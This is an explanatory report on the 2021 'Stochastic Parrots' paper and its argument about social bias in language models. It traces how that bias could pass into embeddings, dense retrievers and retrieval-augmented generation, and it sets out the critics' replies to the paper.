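# The "Stochastic Parrots" Critique of Social Bias in Language Models, and Its Tests in Retrieval and Embedding Systems

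## Background: the 2021 paper, language models and retrieval

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?* is a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The authors presented it online in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. A language model is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on language models.

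"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" responded to a race to build larger language models. BERT, a Google model that the paper lists under 2019, had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Switch-C, which Google released in 2021, had about 1.6 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. Bender and colleagues discuss four problems with this growth. First, training takes energy and money, and the people who suffer most from climate change seldom benefit from the models. Second, the training data becomes too large for anyone to inspect, and it over-represents what they call the hegemonic viewpoint, the outlook of a society's dominant groups taken as the norm. Third, researchers work on beating benchmarks with ever larger models when they could be looking for other routes to language understanding. Fourth, fluent machine text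 can harm people, for example by stereotyping them or, in one case, by leading to the wrongful arrest of a Palestinian man after a translation system rendered his "good morning" as "attack them". This report covers the argument about social bias, which runs through the paper's discussions of training data and harms.

A dispute at Google, where Gebru and Mitchell jointly led the AI ethics team, made the paper famous before it was published. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that in November 2020 an executive told Gebru to retract the paper or remove her name and her team members' names from it; Gebru replied with conditions for staying, and Google immediately ended her employment, which the company calls a resignation and Gebru calls a firing. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff in an email printed in Platformer's *The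 withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* that the authors had allowed one day for a review that takes two weeks and had ignored newer work on energy efficiency and reducing bias. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 for removing confidential documents from its network, after she had publicly attacked its treatment of Gebru.

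Mitchell signed the published version as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to the acknowledgements, seven people wrote the paper and some had to remove their names at their employer's demand.

### How a language model learns

Bender and colleagues define a language model by its training task. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each token is, a token being a character, a word or a piece of a word. Some models work from the preceding tokens only; BERT works from the tokens on both sides of a gap. During training, a program takes a passage, has the model assign a probability to every token that could fill the next place, and then adjusts the parameters a little so that the token which really stood there would receive a higher probability. For a text of tokens w₁ to w_T, a model that predicts from left to right learns by lowering this sum:

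L = − Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The true next word adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Over billions of words, the adjustments push the model towards whatever helps it predict text.

Spelling, grammar, facts and writers' habits in describing people all make text predictable. The 2021 paper gives the example of "women doctors", a phrase that suggests "doctor" by itself means someone who is not a woman. If many writers use this phrase and mostly follow a plain "doctor" with "he", a model lowers its training loss by giving "he" a higher probability than "she" after "doctor". The loss formula does not distinguish this habit from subject-verb agreement. It also does not take into account whether the habit reflects the actual number of male doctors, a stereotype, or some of each.

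Chatbot companies now add alignment training after this predictive stage to teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. This practice became widespread only after 2021, so the original critique concerns models without alignment training.

The metaphor in the title refers to a separate claim. "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model stitches together word forms according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning", much as a parrot repeats sounds. They reason that the training data contains only form, whereas people who speak intend to convey something and have some idea of who is listening. Other researchers reject this description, citing evidence such as a representation of the board that they found inside a small model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello.

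Researchers can assess the claim about bias without settling that argument, because a system could pick up a prejudice from text it understood, as people do, or reproduce it from word frequencies without understanding anything. Either way, they can change a name or a pronoun in the input and measure how the output changes. The metaphor is still relevant to readers, who tend to assume that somebody means what a fluent text says and so may mistake a stereotype in machine text for a person's considered view.

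### Embeddings and retrievers

To predict text, a model first has to turn it into numbers, and engineers have found uses for the numbers themselves. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word or a text, placed so that similar texts lie close together. An embedding model is the model that produces it. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two embeddings u and v as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

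cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (√Σᵢ uᵢ² × √Σᵢ vᵢ²)

The top of the fraction, called the dot product, multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. The cosine is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, it is 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4) and (4, 3), and 0 for (3, 4) and (4, −3). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of positions. Many search systems use the dot product alone, which equals the cosine when every embedding has length one.

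A retriever picks documents for a query from a set of texts called the document collection. Sparse retrievers compare words, while dense retrievers compare embeddings. BM25, the standard sparse method, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the document's length. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, illustrate the difference with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, where the passage that answers it calls the character a "villain". A sparse retriever has trouble finding that passage, but a dense retriever can find it because the two expressions have similar embeddings.

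Karpukhin and colleagues built their retriever from two copies of BERT, one for questions and one for passages. They trained the pair to give a question and its answering passage a high dot product, and the question and other passages a lower one. On a set of real Google searches, the top 20 results included a passage with the answer for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, on a set whose questions people had written while looking at the passage, and so largely in the passage's own words. The most important result for the bias question is that the retriever needed only a thousand example questions to overtake BM25. Most of its information about which words belong together must therefore already have been in BERT.

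The 2021 critique is relevant to search technology because BERT is one of the models that Bender and colleagues discuss. Newer embedding models are also built on language models. *Bag of concepts can enhance other text representations for medical systematic review* (2026) describes two current ones, Qwen3-Embedding and EmbeddingGemma, as derived from the large language models Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Qwen3 models also wrote some of the text in Qwen3-Embedding's training data. If a language model has learned to associate "surgeon" with men, a retriever built on it could inherit that association in the same way as the useful link between "bad guy" and "villain". BM25 has no learned associations, although it too can only return what the documents contain. How far real embedding models carry such associations has to be measured.

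Language models can also modify the query itself through query expansion, which adds related words to a query before the search is run. In one current method, a language model writes an imaginary answer to the query and the retriever looks for documents that resemble it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that the retriever will match the invented text whether or not the document collection supports it.

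Bender and colleagues warn in a few sentences that biases in a model used for query expansion could influence search results, and that biased embeddings could distort the decisions of text classifiers. They do not examine dense retrieval or the systems that combine it with text generation. Later researchers extended the critique to both.

### A query's path through a retrieval-augmented system

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever first finds documents, and a language model, called the generator, then uses them to write an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the term and presented such a system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020).

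Before the system took any questions, Lewis and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, computed an embedding for each and stored them in an index. If a user asks, "Who pioneered open-heart surgery?", the query encoder, a version of BERT, turns the question into an embedding of 768 numbers. A search program then finds the k passages whose embeddings have the highest dot products with the question's embedding, where k is a small number such as five or ten. The generator uses the question and the retrieved passages to write an answer token by token.

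In the simpler of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues tested, the probability of an answer y to a query x is a weighted average over the retrieved documents z:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The retriever provides the weight p(z | x), and the generator provides p(y | x, z). In an invented example, the retriever returns two passages, and there are two possible answers, surgeon A and surgeon B. The generator gives A a probability of 0.9 based on the first passage and 0.2 based on the second. If the retriever weights the passages 0.7 and 0.3, A's overall probability is 0.69. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.41 and B becomes the more likely answer, even though the passages and the generator haven't changed.

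Most current systems are less tightly integrated than this. According to Tang and colleagues, developers usually take an already trained language model and paste the retrieved passages into its prompt. Dense retrieval is the most common method, often combined with BM25. A second model, the reranker, may reorder the results before they reach the generator. In what Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG, the language model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop.

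Social bias could enter such a system at three places:

- **The document collection.** If Wikipedia has few articles on women surgeons, or belittling ones, then even a retriever with no bias of its own has nothing better to return.
- **The retriever.** Good articles on women surgeons may exist and still miss the top k, because their embeddings lie farther from the embedding of the query.
- **The generator.** Relevant and balanced passages may reach the language model, which may nevertheless write an answer that follows the patterns of its own training data.

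The generator still relies partly on its own learned patterns when it is given retrieved documents. When Lewis and colleagues tested their system on the Google search questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, using information stored in its parameters. In an agentic system, the same model also writes the search queries, so its patterns can influence which documents are retrieved. An experimenter therefore can't tell from a biased final answer alone where the bias came from, and has to vary one component while holding the other two fixed.

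### Two kinds of harm

Researchers commonly sort the harms called "bias" into two kinds. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) takes the distinction from earlier work by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and others. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, for example through stereotyping or erasure. A search engine that returns only men for a query about great surgeons causes this kind of harm, even if nobody loses a job as a result. Allocational harm occurs when a system withholds a job, a loan or another good from members of a group, as when a recruiter's search tool ranks women below equally qualified men and fewer women get interviews.

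Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm matters in its own right, because language is one of the ways societies label and rank groups. Of the 146 papers on bias in language technology that they surveyed, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Papers on embeddings, the largest group in the survey, were especially likely to cite unmeasured downstream effects, such as unfair résumé filtering, as justification for the work.

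## The authors' case: from who writes on the web to who is harmed

Bender and colleagues make their case on bias in two parts of the paper. One explains why even a very large collection of web text over-represents dominant groups, and the other traces what may happen once people use a model trained on that text. Their argument has nine steps, numbered below. Steps 1 to 4, on web text, each add support to the conclusion, so it could still hold if one of them were false. Most of the later steps depend on the one before. For instance, if readers ignored the stereotypes in machine-generated text, that text could not lead them to discriminate.

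### Who ends up in the training data

Common Crawl, an archive of web pages from which OpenAI took much of GPT-3's training data, held petabytes of data collected over eight years. "Stochastic Parrots" argues that a dataset's size does not guarantee its diversity, because people with dominant views are more likely to get through each of four stages between the population and the finished dataset.

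1. Access and participation are unequal. Young people and people in developed countries have more access to the internet, so they write more of its text. The sites that developers favour narrow the group further. OpenAI built the training data of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey by the Pew Research Center, 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men, and 64% were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8–15% were women or girls.
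2. Moderation drives people out. The authors cite research by Leslie Kay Jones, who documented several cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats and left the senders' accounts open. Jones lists domestic abuse victims, trans people, immigrants and disabled people among those who face harassment there. When such people leave or fall silent, the remaining users shape the site to suit themselves, and it becomes still less welcoming.
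3. Crawlers miss the places where people go instead. A crawler is a program that collects web pages by following links. Some older adults in the US and UK prefer blogs to social media for sensitive subjects, and their blogs discuss in detail what age discrimination is and what it does to people. Few links lead to or from these blogs, so a crawler is less likely to find them.
4. Filters remove more of what is left. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise documents similar to GPT-2's Reddit-linked pages, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and kept the pages from Common Crawl that passed. This reportedly removed unintelligible pages, but nobody had measured what else it removed. Google's researchers cleaned the C4 dataset, from which Switch-C learned, by discarding every page that contained any of about 400 banned words. Most of the words relate to sex, and a few are racial slurs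 or white supremacist terms. The list catches pornography and some hate speech. It also catches pages on which gay men use the word "twink" about themselves, and so removes text that describes a marginalised group in a positive light.

The effects of these stages multiply. If each r is the number of times likelier one group's text is to get through a stage than another group's, then:

odds in the training data = odds in the population × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄

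The starting odds of men to women are about even, so Reddit's 67 to 33 split gives an r₁ of about 2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that moderation had no effect and that crawling and filtering favoured men's text by factors of 1.2 and 1.25. Men would then have written 75% of the final dataset, though neither of these factors looks large on its own. The paper gives figures only for the participation stage, and those count users, who may write very different amounts.

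The authors then conclude from who writes on the web that, for US and UK English, white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views take up a larger share of the training data than of the general population. They measure neither share. The surveys of Reddit and Wikipedia did not cover opinions, and a site with mostly male users is not necessarily misogynistic. The closest evidence in the paper comes from Samuel Gehman and colleagues, who found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. This shows that the data contained a lot of objectionable text, but not that such views were over-represented. Later researchers tested the filtering step directly.

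### Value lock

Even a dataset that represented everyone fairly when it was collected would become outdated. Social movements change how people talk, often on purpose, and a model trained before the change keeps using the older wording. Technology that relies on the model can then keep older and less inclusive ways of understanding people in place, a risk the authors call value lock.

Their example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence towards Black people. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered more shootings of Black people and covered them sooner. They also wrote and updated articles on older shootings, connecting separate incidents into one story. A model trained on an earlier copy of Wikipedia would have learned from text that lacked many of these articles and connections.

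The authors doubted that regular retraining would solve the problem, because they expected computing costs to prevent even large companies from retraining their biggest models often enough. A new way of speaking can also have little effect on a model trained on a huge dataset, since a phrase that occurs in one passage out of ten thousand contributes very little to the training loss. Some movements leave hardly any text to learn from. News organisations tend to ignore peaceful protests and to cover dramatic or violent ones, usually critically, so a model trained on up-to-date news would still learn a distorted account. Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of texts, might help, but somebody would have to choose the texts and find a way to check the result.

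Retraining can become cheaper, but more computing cannot supply coverage that journalists never produced. The authors do not discuss another option, leaving the model unchanged and letting it look things up in a document collection that somebody keeps current.

### Why audits cannot find every bias

By 2021 researchers had found many biases in language models. Ben Hutchinson and colleagues showed that BERT associates phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and that texts about mental illness mention gun violence, homelessness and drug addiction disproportionately often. Other studies found that BERT, GPT-2 and similar models encode more bias against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups than the combined biases against each group would predict.

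Some of the research the paper draws on was the team's own. In slides for a talk in September 2022, Bender credited Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson as collaborators, though they are not on the published author list. Hutchinson led the study of disability, and Díaz co-wrote the one on older bloggers.

Bender and colleagues value such audits but give three reasons why the audits can't uncover every bias. One is that the measuring tools are biased too. Auditors usually score a model's output with another program, such as Perspective API, which rates how toxic a text is. Prabhakaran and other researchers found that Perspective rates sentences as more toxic when they mention a marginalised group, or even when they contain certain names.

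Auditors must also decide in advance which groups to look at. Most of the studies started from the characteristics that US law protects, such as race and gender, as Americans understand them. Other societies discriminate along other lines, and auditors will not test for a kind of discrimination they don't know about.

The remaining reason is political. Certifying a model as safe requires a definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. The #MeToo movement changed what many people regard as sexual harassment, and in surveys, men and women judge online harassment differently. Any definition a developer writes into a program will match some people's views and conflict with others'.

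Because auditors must choose groups in advance, an audit that finds no bias can't rule out bias against the groups it left out, but this limit doesn't cast doubt on a bias that an audit does find. Faulty measuring tools can make an audit miss real bias or report bias that isn't there. If a program treats the word "gay" as toxic, for example, an auditor who relies on it may report hostility in a harmless sentence. Experiments that swap a name or pronoun and measure a simple outcome, such as a change in a document's rank, avoid this problem, although someone still has to choose the names.

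### The chain of harms

People in privileged positions write much of the training data, and their text contains their biases. Bender and colleagues describe biases that range from subtle to blatant. The phrase "both genders" leaves out people who are neither. "Illegal immigrants" and "undocumented immigrants" are competing descriptions of the same people. Calling a woman's account of sexism a "tantrum" treats the sexism as normal and the woman as a child. Racial slurs are at the blatant end. A list of banned words can catch slurs but not "tantrum", because it is an ordinary word.

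5. The model picks up these associations in training. This alone need not hurt anybody. In a question-and-answer piece for Northeastern University, Bender pointed out that historians can use the same tendency to study the attitudes in large bodies of old text.
6. The model writes text that repeats the associations and may amplify them. If "he" follows "doctor" in 70% of passages, for example, a program that always chooses the likeliest word will write "he" every time. The study that the authors cite for amplification, again by Gehman and colleagues, found that models can write highly toxic sentences after harmless prompts. Such output is more toxic than the prompt, but it could still be no more toxic than the training data.
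7. People publish the text, and others read it. Readers from the stereotyped group may experience it as a microaggression, a small slight of the kind that wears people down, or may suffer from stereotype threat, the pressure of possibly confirming a low opinion of one's group. Other readers may learn a stereotype or have an existing one strengthened.
8. Some of those readers then discriminate, knowingly or not. The people they discriminate against may suffer anything from belittlement to the loss of an opportunity. At this step a representational harm becomes an allocational one.
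9. Developers collect web text for the next model, including text that the last one wrote. The stereotypes then enter training again, in greater numbers.

Models can also reproduce openly abusive language from their training data. The authors expect this to cause more acute harm than subtler bias, including violence. It can also damage the reputation of whoever appears to have written it. The authors also discuss deliberate misuse, citing research by Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill a message board with such text to make a potential recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people.

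The authors present all this as a forecast. For steps 7 and 8, they rely on psychological research on slights and stereotypes and legal scholarship on discrimination. They cite no study of people who read biased machine text and then treated someone worse, and few people had read much machine text at the time. A stereotype probably hurts or persuades in much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, but experiments on readers are needed to measure how strong the effect is.

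### The passages on embeddings and query expansion

In steps 7 and 8, a person reads the model's output. Language models also run inside other systems, where nobody sees their output. Bender and colleagues cover this use in a three-sentence paragraph, the part of the paper closest to retrieval.

The authors discuss classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. A company might use one to divide job applications into promising and unpromising. If the classifier takes embeddings as its input, a bias in the embeddings can affect its decisions, and people may lose a job or their reputation. The authors consider this case especially pernicious because it is "largely invisible" both to the user of the system and to the people it judges. The recruiter sees only a score and a rejected applicant learns only of the rejection, so neither has an insulting sentence to object to. The authors cite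 as their source a 2017 blog post in which Robyn Speer presented a set of word embeddings with fewer stereotypes.

The other sentence concerns query expansion. A biased model could add words to a query that change the search results and worsen a kind of harm that Safiya Noble documented in her 2018 book *Algorithms of Oppression*. When a search engine answers a query about a group with degrading results, those results reinforce stereotypes and hurt members of the group who see them. Noble wrote about search engines, and it was the authors who suggested that language models "could" make the problem worse.

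The query expansion warning applies to current systems almost unchanged. If someone searches for "great surgeons" and a language model adds "he" and "his" to the query, even BM25 will give higher scores to pages about men. Two newer methods, searching with a hypothetical answer and agentic RAG, give a model more opportunity to influence a search than query expansion does.

The sentences on classifiers apply to dense retrieval only by analogy. A classifier judges one embedding at a time, whereas a dense retriever compares two. Suppose that one direction in the space of embeddings separates texts about men from texts about women. The dot product of a query q and a document d then splits into two parts:

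q · d = (match on everything else) + q_g × d_g

Here q_g and d_g are the positions of the query and the document along the gender direction. Suppose two biographies of surgeons match the query equally well in every other respect, but the man's lies at +0.3 and the woman's at −0.3. If the model has learned to associate "surgeon" with men, the query might lie at +0.1. The man's biography then scores 0.06 higher, which can decide which one reaches the top k. If the query lies at 0, the biographies tie, even though their embeddings haven't changed. A simple classifier multiplies the document's position by a fixed weight, so it favours the same group every time. A retriever may favour men on one query, women on another and neither on a third. Evidence that biased embeddings distort classifiers therefore makes bias in dense retrieval plausible but doesn't establish how often it occurs or whom it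 affects.

"Stochastic Parrots" (2021) does not discuss dense retrieval or RAG, and its 158 references do not include the 2020 papers by Karpukhin and colleagues and by Lewis and colleagues. The closest work it cites is BERTserini, a question-answering system that joins a conventional search engine to BERT, which it mentions only as one example of BERT's many uses. The paper does not address whether a retriever's bias would reach the answer that a generator writes, or whether balanced documents could counteract a generator's own bias, so it is not evidence for any answer to those questions.

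### The remedy: curate, document and collect less

Bender and colleagues propose that developers decide what to put into a dataset instead of collecting the whole web and then trying to remove the worst of it. They recommend seeking out communities with little presence online, and point to scholars who turned to oral history because colonial views dominate the written record. They model the effort involved on that of archives, which devote a large part of their resources to choosing and describing what they hold.

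They also want developers to document the data they collect. A team that doesn't do this builds up what the authors call documentation debt, where its datasets are undocumented and too large to document afterwards. At six bytes to a word, the 745 gigabytes behind Switch-C come to about 124 billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 2,800 years to finish. BERT's 16 gigabytes, the smallest dataset the authors list, would take about 60 years.

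The documentation the authors call for records where the texts came from, why the developers chose them, what the model is for and whom its errors might hurt. It does not require anyone to read every text. The paper refers readers to three existing formats, each from a team that included one of its authors: Bender's data statements, Gebru's datasheets for datasets and Mitchell's model cards. The authors argue that developers should include the cost of documentation in a dataset's budget and collect only as much data as that budget allows them to document thoroughly.

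Curating training data could change what a model learns, while documenting it lets outsiders find out more about the data and hold someone responsible. A well-documented dataset can still be as biased as any other. The authors report no experiment in which a curated dataset produced a less biased model. Their advice covers only training data, not the document collection a search system retrieves from.

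The authors consider how using smaller models might harm disadvantaged people. Larger language models have helped improve speech recognition, and therefore the automatic captions that many deaf people use. The authors reply that engineers can look for other ways to improve captions. If large models prove necessary, the authors would treat them as a technology with both good and harmful uses, and they suggest regulation and watermarks for machine-written text as possible safeguards.

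### What the authors have said since

In an October 2024 interview about the paper, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalls that in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of larger systems. In speech transcription, for example, a model helped to choose between several possible word sequences, but the information came from the recording. The authors felt they were "on thin ice" when they wrote about machine-written text, because they doubted that many people would want it. ChatGPT later showed that many did. The paper thus gave most of its attention to machine-written text, which was then an uncommon use, and only three sentences to the use of models as components, which was then the main one.

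Bender says the authors left out the exploitation of workers who label data for AI companies, although researchers had identified such work as likely to be exploitative as early as 2011. She says they also missed what she calls data theft, the use of people's writing and art without permission. Labour has since become a regular part of the critique. Bender's lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026) lists "ghost work", the hidden human labour behind automated systems, alongside the reinforcement of a white racial outlook. The omission of labour also matters for the argument about bias, because workers who label and filter text influence what a model learns, and none of the nine steps includes them.

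*Stochastic Parrots Day* (2023), a web page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after leaving Google, states that many of the predicted harms have occurred. Its two examples are exploited workers who filter hateful content and an engineer who believed chatbots are sentient. Neither example involves stereotypes in machine text leading to discrimination, so the page adds little support to steps 7 and 8.

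Bender has also become more critical of research on bias. In the *Unsafe AI for Education* interview, Bender says that much of this work only documents a bias or looks for a technical fix, and that researchers rarely ask why anyone is using the technology for the task. Bender also describes word embeddings as mixing grammar, meaning and social associations in a single representation. If so, engineers may find it hard to remove the social associations without damaging the rest.

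The largest addition concerns search. In *Situating Search*, Shah and Bender (2022) responded to proposals from Google for systems in which a language model would answer queries as an expert might. They accept that language models can be "extremely useful components of larger systems", but deny that this makes them trustworthy sources. In one of their examples, a tenant asks, "Who can help me avoid being evicted?" The relevant web pages come from government offices, religious and secular charities, and firms that prey on people in trouble. A list of results shows the tenant that these sources differ, whereas a single answer blended from several of them hides those differences and sounds final. Shah and Bender were writing about systems that might attach a source to an answer after composing it. A RAG system retrieves its documents first, but the objection still applies because the system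 merges several documents into one answer.

In two of Bender's examples, Google took its answer from existing web pages and generated no text. Shah and Bender recount that in 2021 Google answered a query for the ugliest language in India with a snippet naming Kannada, which about 40 million people speak. In the interview, Bender describes asking Google when "people" came to America and getting the date of the first European colony. When she asked about "humans" instead, the answer was roughly 33,000 years ago. Bender observes that an Indigenous child who asked the question about "people" would learn that their ancestors were not people. These single queries don't show whether the fault lay in the pages, the ranking or the choice of snippet, but they do show that retrieval can deliver a demeaning answer without a generator.

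This complicates a position that Bender took in a 2024 talk. In the slides, *Risks of using "generative AI" for information access*, Bender (2024) describes search engines that connect people with sources as incredibly useful, and locates the problem in the step from finding information to generating it. That claim is about reliability. For the harm from stereotypes, Bender cites Noble's book on search engines and Latanya Sweeney's 2013 study of discrimination in online advertising, neither of which is about generated text. These sources suggest that replacing generation with retrieval would leave part of the social bias problem in place.

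### The claims, one by one

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to that term because it lumps together unrelated technologies, such as transcription, recommendation and text generation. The critique of bias also covers several technologies, and evidence about one of them does not settle the claims about another. It divides into claims that researchers can test separately:

- Filters remove more text by or about marginalised groups. Researchers can run a filter on pages whose authors they know and compare the rejection rates. Equal rates would refute step 4 but leave the gap in participation untouched.
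- Dominant views take up a larger share of the training data than of the population. A test needs figures for both, for instance from a sample of the dataset and an opinion survey.
- Models learn the resulting associations and keep them. For today's chatbots, the test has to come after alignment training.
- Models amplify what they learn. The rate of a stereotype in the output would have to exceed its rate in the training data.
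- Models lock in older values. Researchers can compare a model's wording with current usage, both with and without recent documents in the prompt.
- Biased embeddings and query expansions change which documents people find. If a document keeps its rank when only the name or pronoun in it changes, that counts against the claim.
- A retriever's bias carries over into the final answer of a RAG system. This claim belongs to later researchers, and the test is to change the retriever alone.
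- People suffer as a result. Measurements of text can't establish this, so researchers have to study the people who read the output or whom a system ranks.
- Curated training data produces less biased models. The fairest test would train the same model twice, on curated and uncurated datasets of equal size.

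## Objections to the critique, and the case for retrieval as a remedy

Two critics published detailed replies to the paper in January 2021, before it was presented. Both accepted that language models can repeat prejudice from their training data, but they objected to the paper's emphasis on size, its underlying values and its proposed remedy. At the end of that year, researchers building a retrieval system proposed a different remedy.

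### Is size the problem?

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, recommends the paper and agrees with most of it, but argues that the title's question about model size is the wrong one. Goldberg, a computer scientist who had read an early draft, points out that the paper's worries concern energy use, training data and harmful output, and that none of them depends on the number of parameters. A small model can learn from bad data as easily as a large one, and it can waste more energy. Switch-C, the largest model for which the paper gives a dataset size, was more efficient than some of the smaller ones in the same table. Goldberg feared that people who heard that models were "too big" would assume that small ones were safe.

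Gebru replied on social media that "Stochastic Parrots" counts the dataset's size as part of the model's size. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a large dataset may still lack diversity, which doesn't make it worse than a small one of the same quality.

Later measurements support Goldberg on parameters. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, asked language models 145 questions to which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as a request for a famous athlete who has broken several records. They scored the answers from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). Without retrieval, the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored −0.52, −0.61 and −0.57. If every answer named one person, between 76% and 81% of the answers were men. The largest gap, between the first two scores, amounts to only six or seven answers, so a fiftyfold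 increase in parameters made little difference. Because the models had similar training data, the comparison doesn't test the effect of a larger dataset.

The best defence of the paper's emphasis is that size makes bias harder to find. Documentation debt grows with the amount of text, whatever its quality. In a comment on Goldberg's text, the user DeNeutoy adds that large models need several graphics processors just to run, which discourages outsiders from studying their biases.

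Another commenter, romanwerpachowski, objects that a small dataset can leave out small groups altogether. The German Credit Dataset, which researchers often use to study fairness in lending, has 1,000 entries. Germany has about 60,000 Sorbs, a Slavic minority, so a random sample of 1,000 residents would contain fewer than one on average. Bender and colleagues want curators to seek out such groups, which would avoid this problem but make their remedy depend heavily on the curators.

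### Undeclared values and missing benefits

Goldberg also objects that the paper treats one political outlook, which he calls North American and left-leaning, as beyond reasonable dispute. Lissack (2021) makes this charge at greater length in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*. Lissack, a philosopher of science, had publicly defended Gebru's departure from Google, but his essay addresses only the paper's content, based on a draft from late December 2020. He says the authors performed a public service by asking whether ever larger models are worth pursuing and by warning that people mistake fluent output for coherent thought.

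Lissack objects that the draft presents advocacy as research, leaves its assumptions unstated, and lists harms without weighing them against benefits. A table of energy use, for instance, means little to a reader who doesn't know how often anyone uses that much energy or what they gain from it. Lissack lists twelve assumptions behind the argument, including that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst-off (a standard Lissack traces to the philosopher John Rawls), that indirect benefits count for little, that microaggressions are a significant harm, and that some people are qualified to decide what text a model should be trained on. Readers who reject some of these assumptions may accept every fact in the paper and still reach a different conclusion.

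Bender answered the point about benefits in Tech Brew's 2021 interview, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*. Bender said that most papers on language models discussed only the benefits, with OpenAI's work as a partial exception, so the authors set out to collect the risks in one place. Bender added that nobody can weigh risks against benefits for language models in general, because the balance depends on the use. This reasonably explains the paper's scope, and the published version does discuss one benefit, better captions for deaf people.

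The charge of undeclared values is harder to dismiss. In the published version, Bender and colleagues call any attempt to program a contested idea of harm "necessarily political", but they don't apply this remark to their own list of harms. A commenter, jvasilakes, replies to Goldberg that papers on larger models also assume, without saying so, that bigger is better, and nobody calls them one-sided. That shows an uneven standard among reviewers, but doesn't settle whether the assumptions in "Stochastic Parrots" are sound.

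Neither complaint refutes a factual claim. A reader can reject all twelve assumptions and still want to know whether filters remove more text by gay men, or whether a search engine ranks women lower.

Lissack's criticism of curation bears more directly on what developers should do. Lissack had built a search tool on curated material and accepts that curation works well for a known purpose, but argues that such a system handles the unexpected poorly and hides weak signals. Curators could also use a model to police what scientists may discuss, and Lissack recalls what Galileo suffered from people who thought they knew better. In the comments on Goldberg's text, romanwerpachowski notes that social scientists have curated their samples by hand for decades and have still done harm. Someone who thinks Reddit is trash will be satisfied with a smaller sample of it than someone who finds it varied.

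Developers can't avoid curation, however. OpenAI's classifier for GPT-3 and the banned-word list for C4 already selected text according to somebody's judgement. Bender and colleagues want developers to make such choices deliberately and write them down, so that critics like Lissack can see and dispute them.

### Describing usage or correcting it

In his most substantial objection, Goldberg reads the paper as assuming that a language model should reflect the world as its developer thinks it should be. He argues that it is at least as legitimate for a developer to want a model that reflects its training data as it is.

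Several uses support this view. A program that detects abusive posts has to recognise slurs, and it can't if its training data contained none. Historians who study old attitudes want a model to keep the prejudices of its texts, a use that Bender also accepts. Novelists may need a model that can produce the speech of foul-mouthed and bigoted characters. Even the phrase "women doctors" belongs in a model that a researcher uses to compare how two groups of writers talk about medicine. Where such language would be out of place, Goldberg would usually have the application's builders deal with it rather than change the language model.

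Some readers thought Goldberg was arguing against a claim that "Stochastic Parrots" doesn't make. DeNeutoy observes that the paper's passage on harms describes only what follows if a model produces certain text and people read it. Goldberg added a note the day after publication, saying that the two views are easy to reconcile if the passage is read as advice to careful users. Their positions on slurs are closer than they first appear. Bender and colleagues criticise the C4 word list partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs, and a model can't learn that usage from data without the words.

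In a longer exchange that followed, a commenter using the name MadamePratolungo argued that Goldberg treats the part of the web that a crawler can collect as if it were the world. Goldberg replied that he had meant only that a model of Reddit should reflect Reddit, and that the right standard depends on the use. He also conceded that current models probably fail even this test, because they exaggerate common patterns and under-represent rare ones, which he called a fault that developers should fix. The commenter answered that a faithful model of Reddit may be useful for studying Reddit but misinforms anyone who wants to know about Muslims. GPT-3 associated Muslims with terrorism because of the text it learned from, although the great majority of the world's roughly two billion Muslims are not violent.

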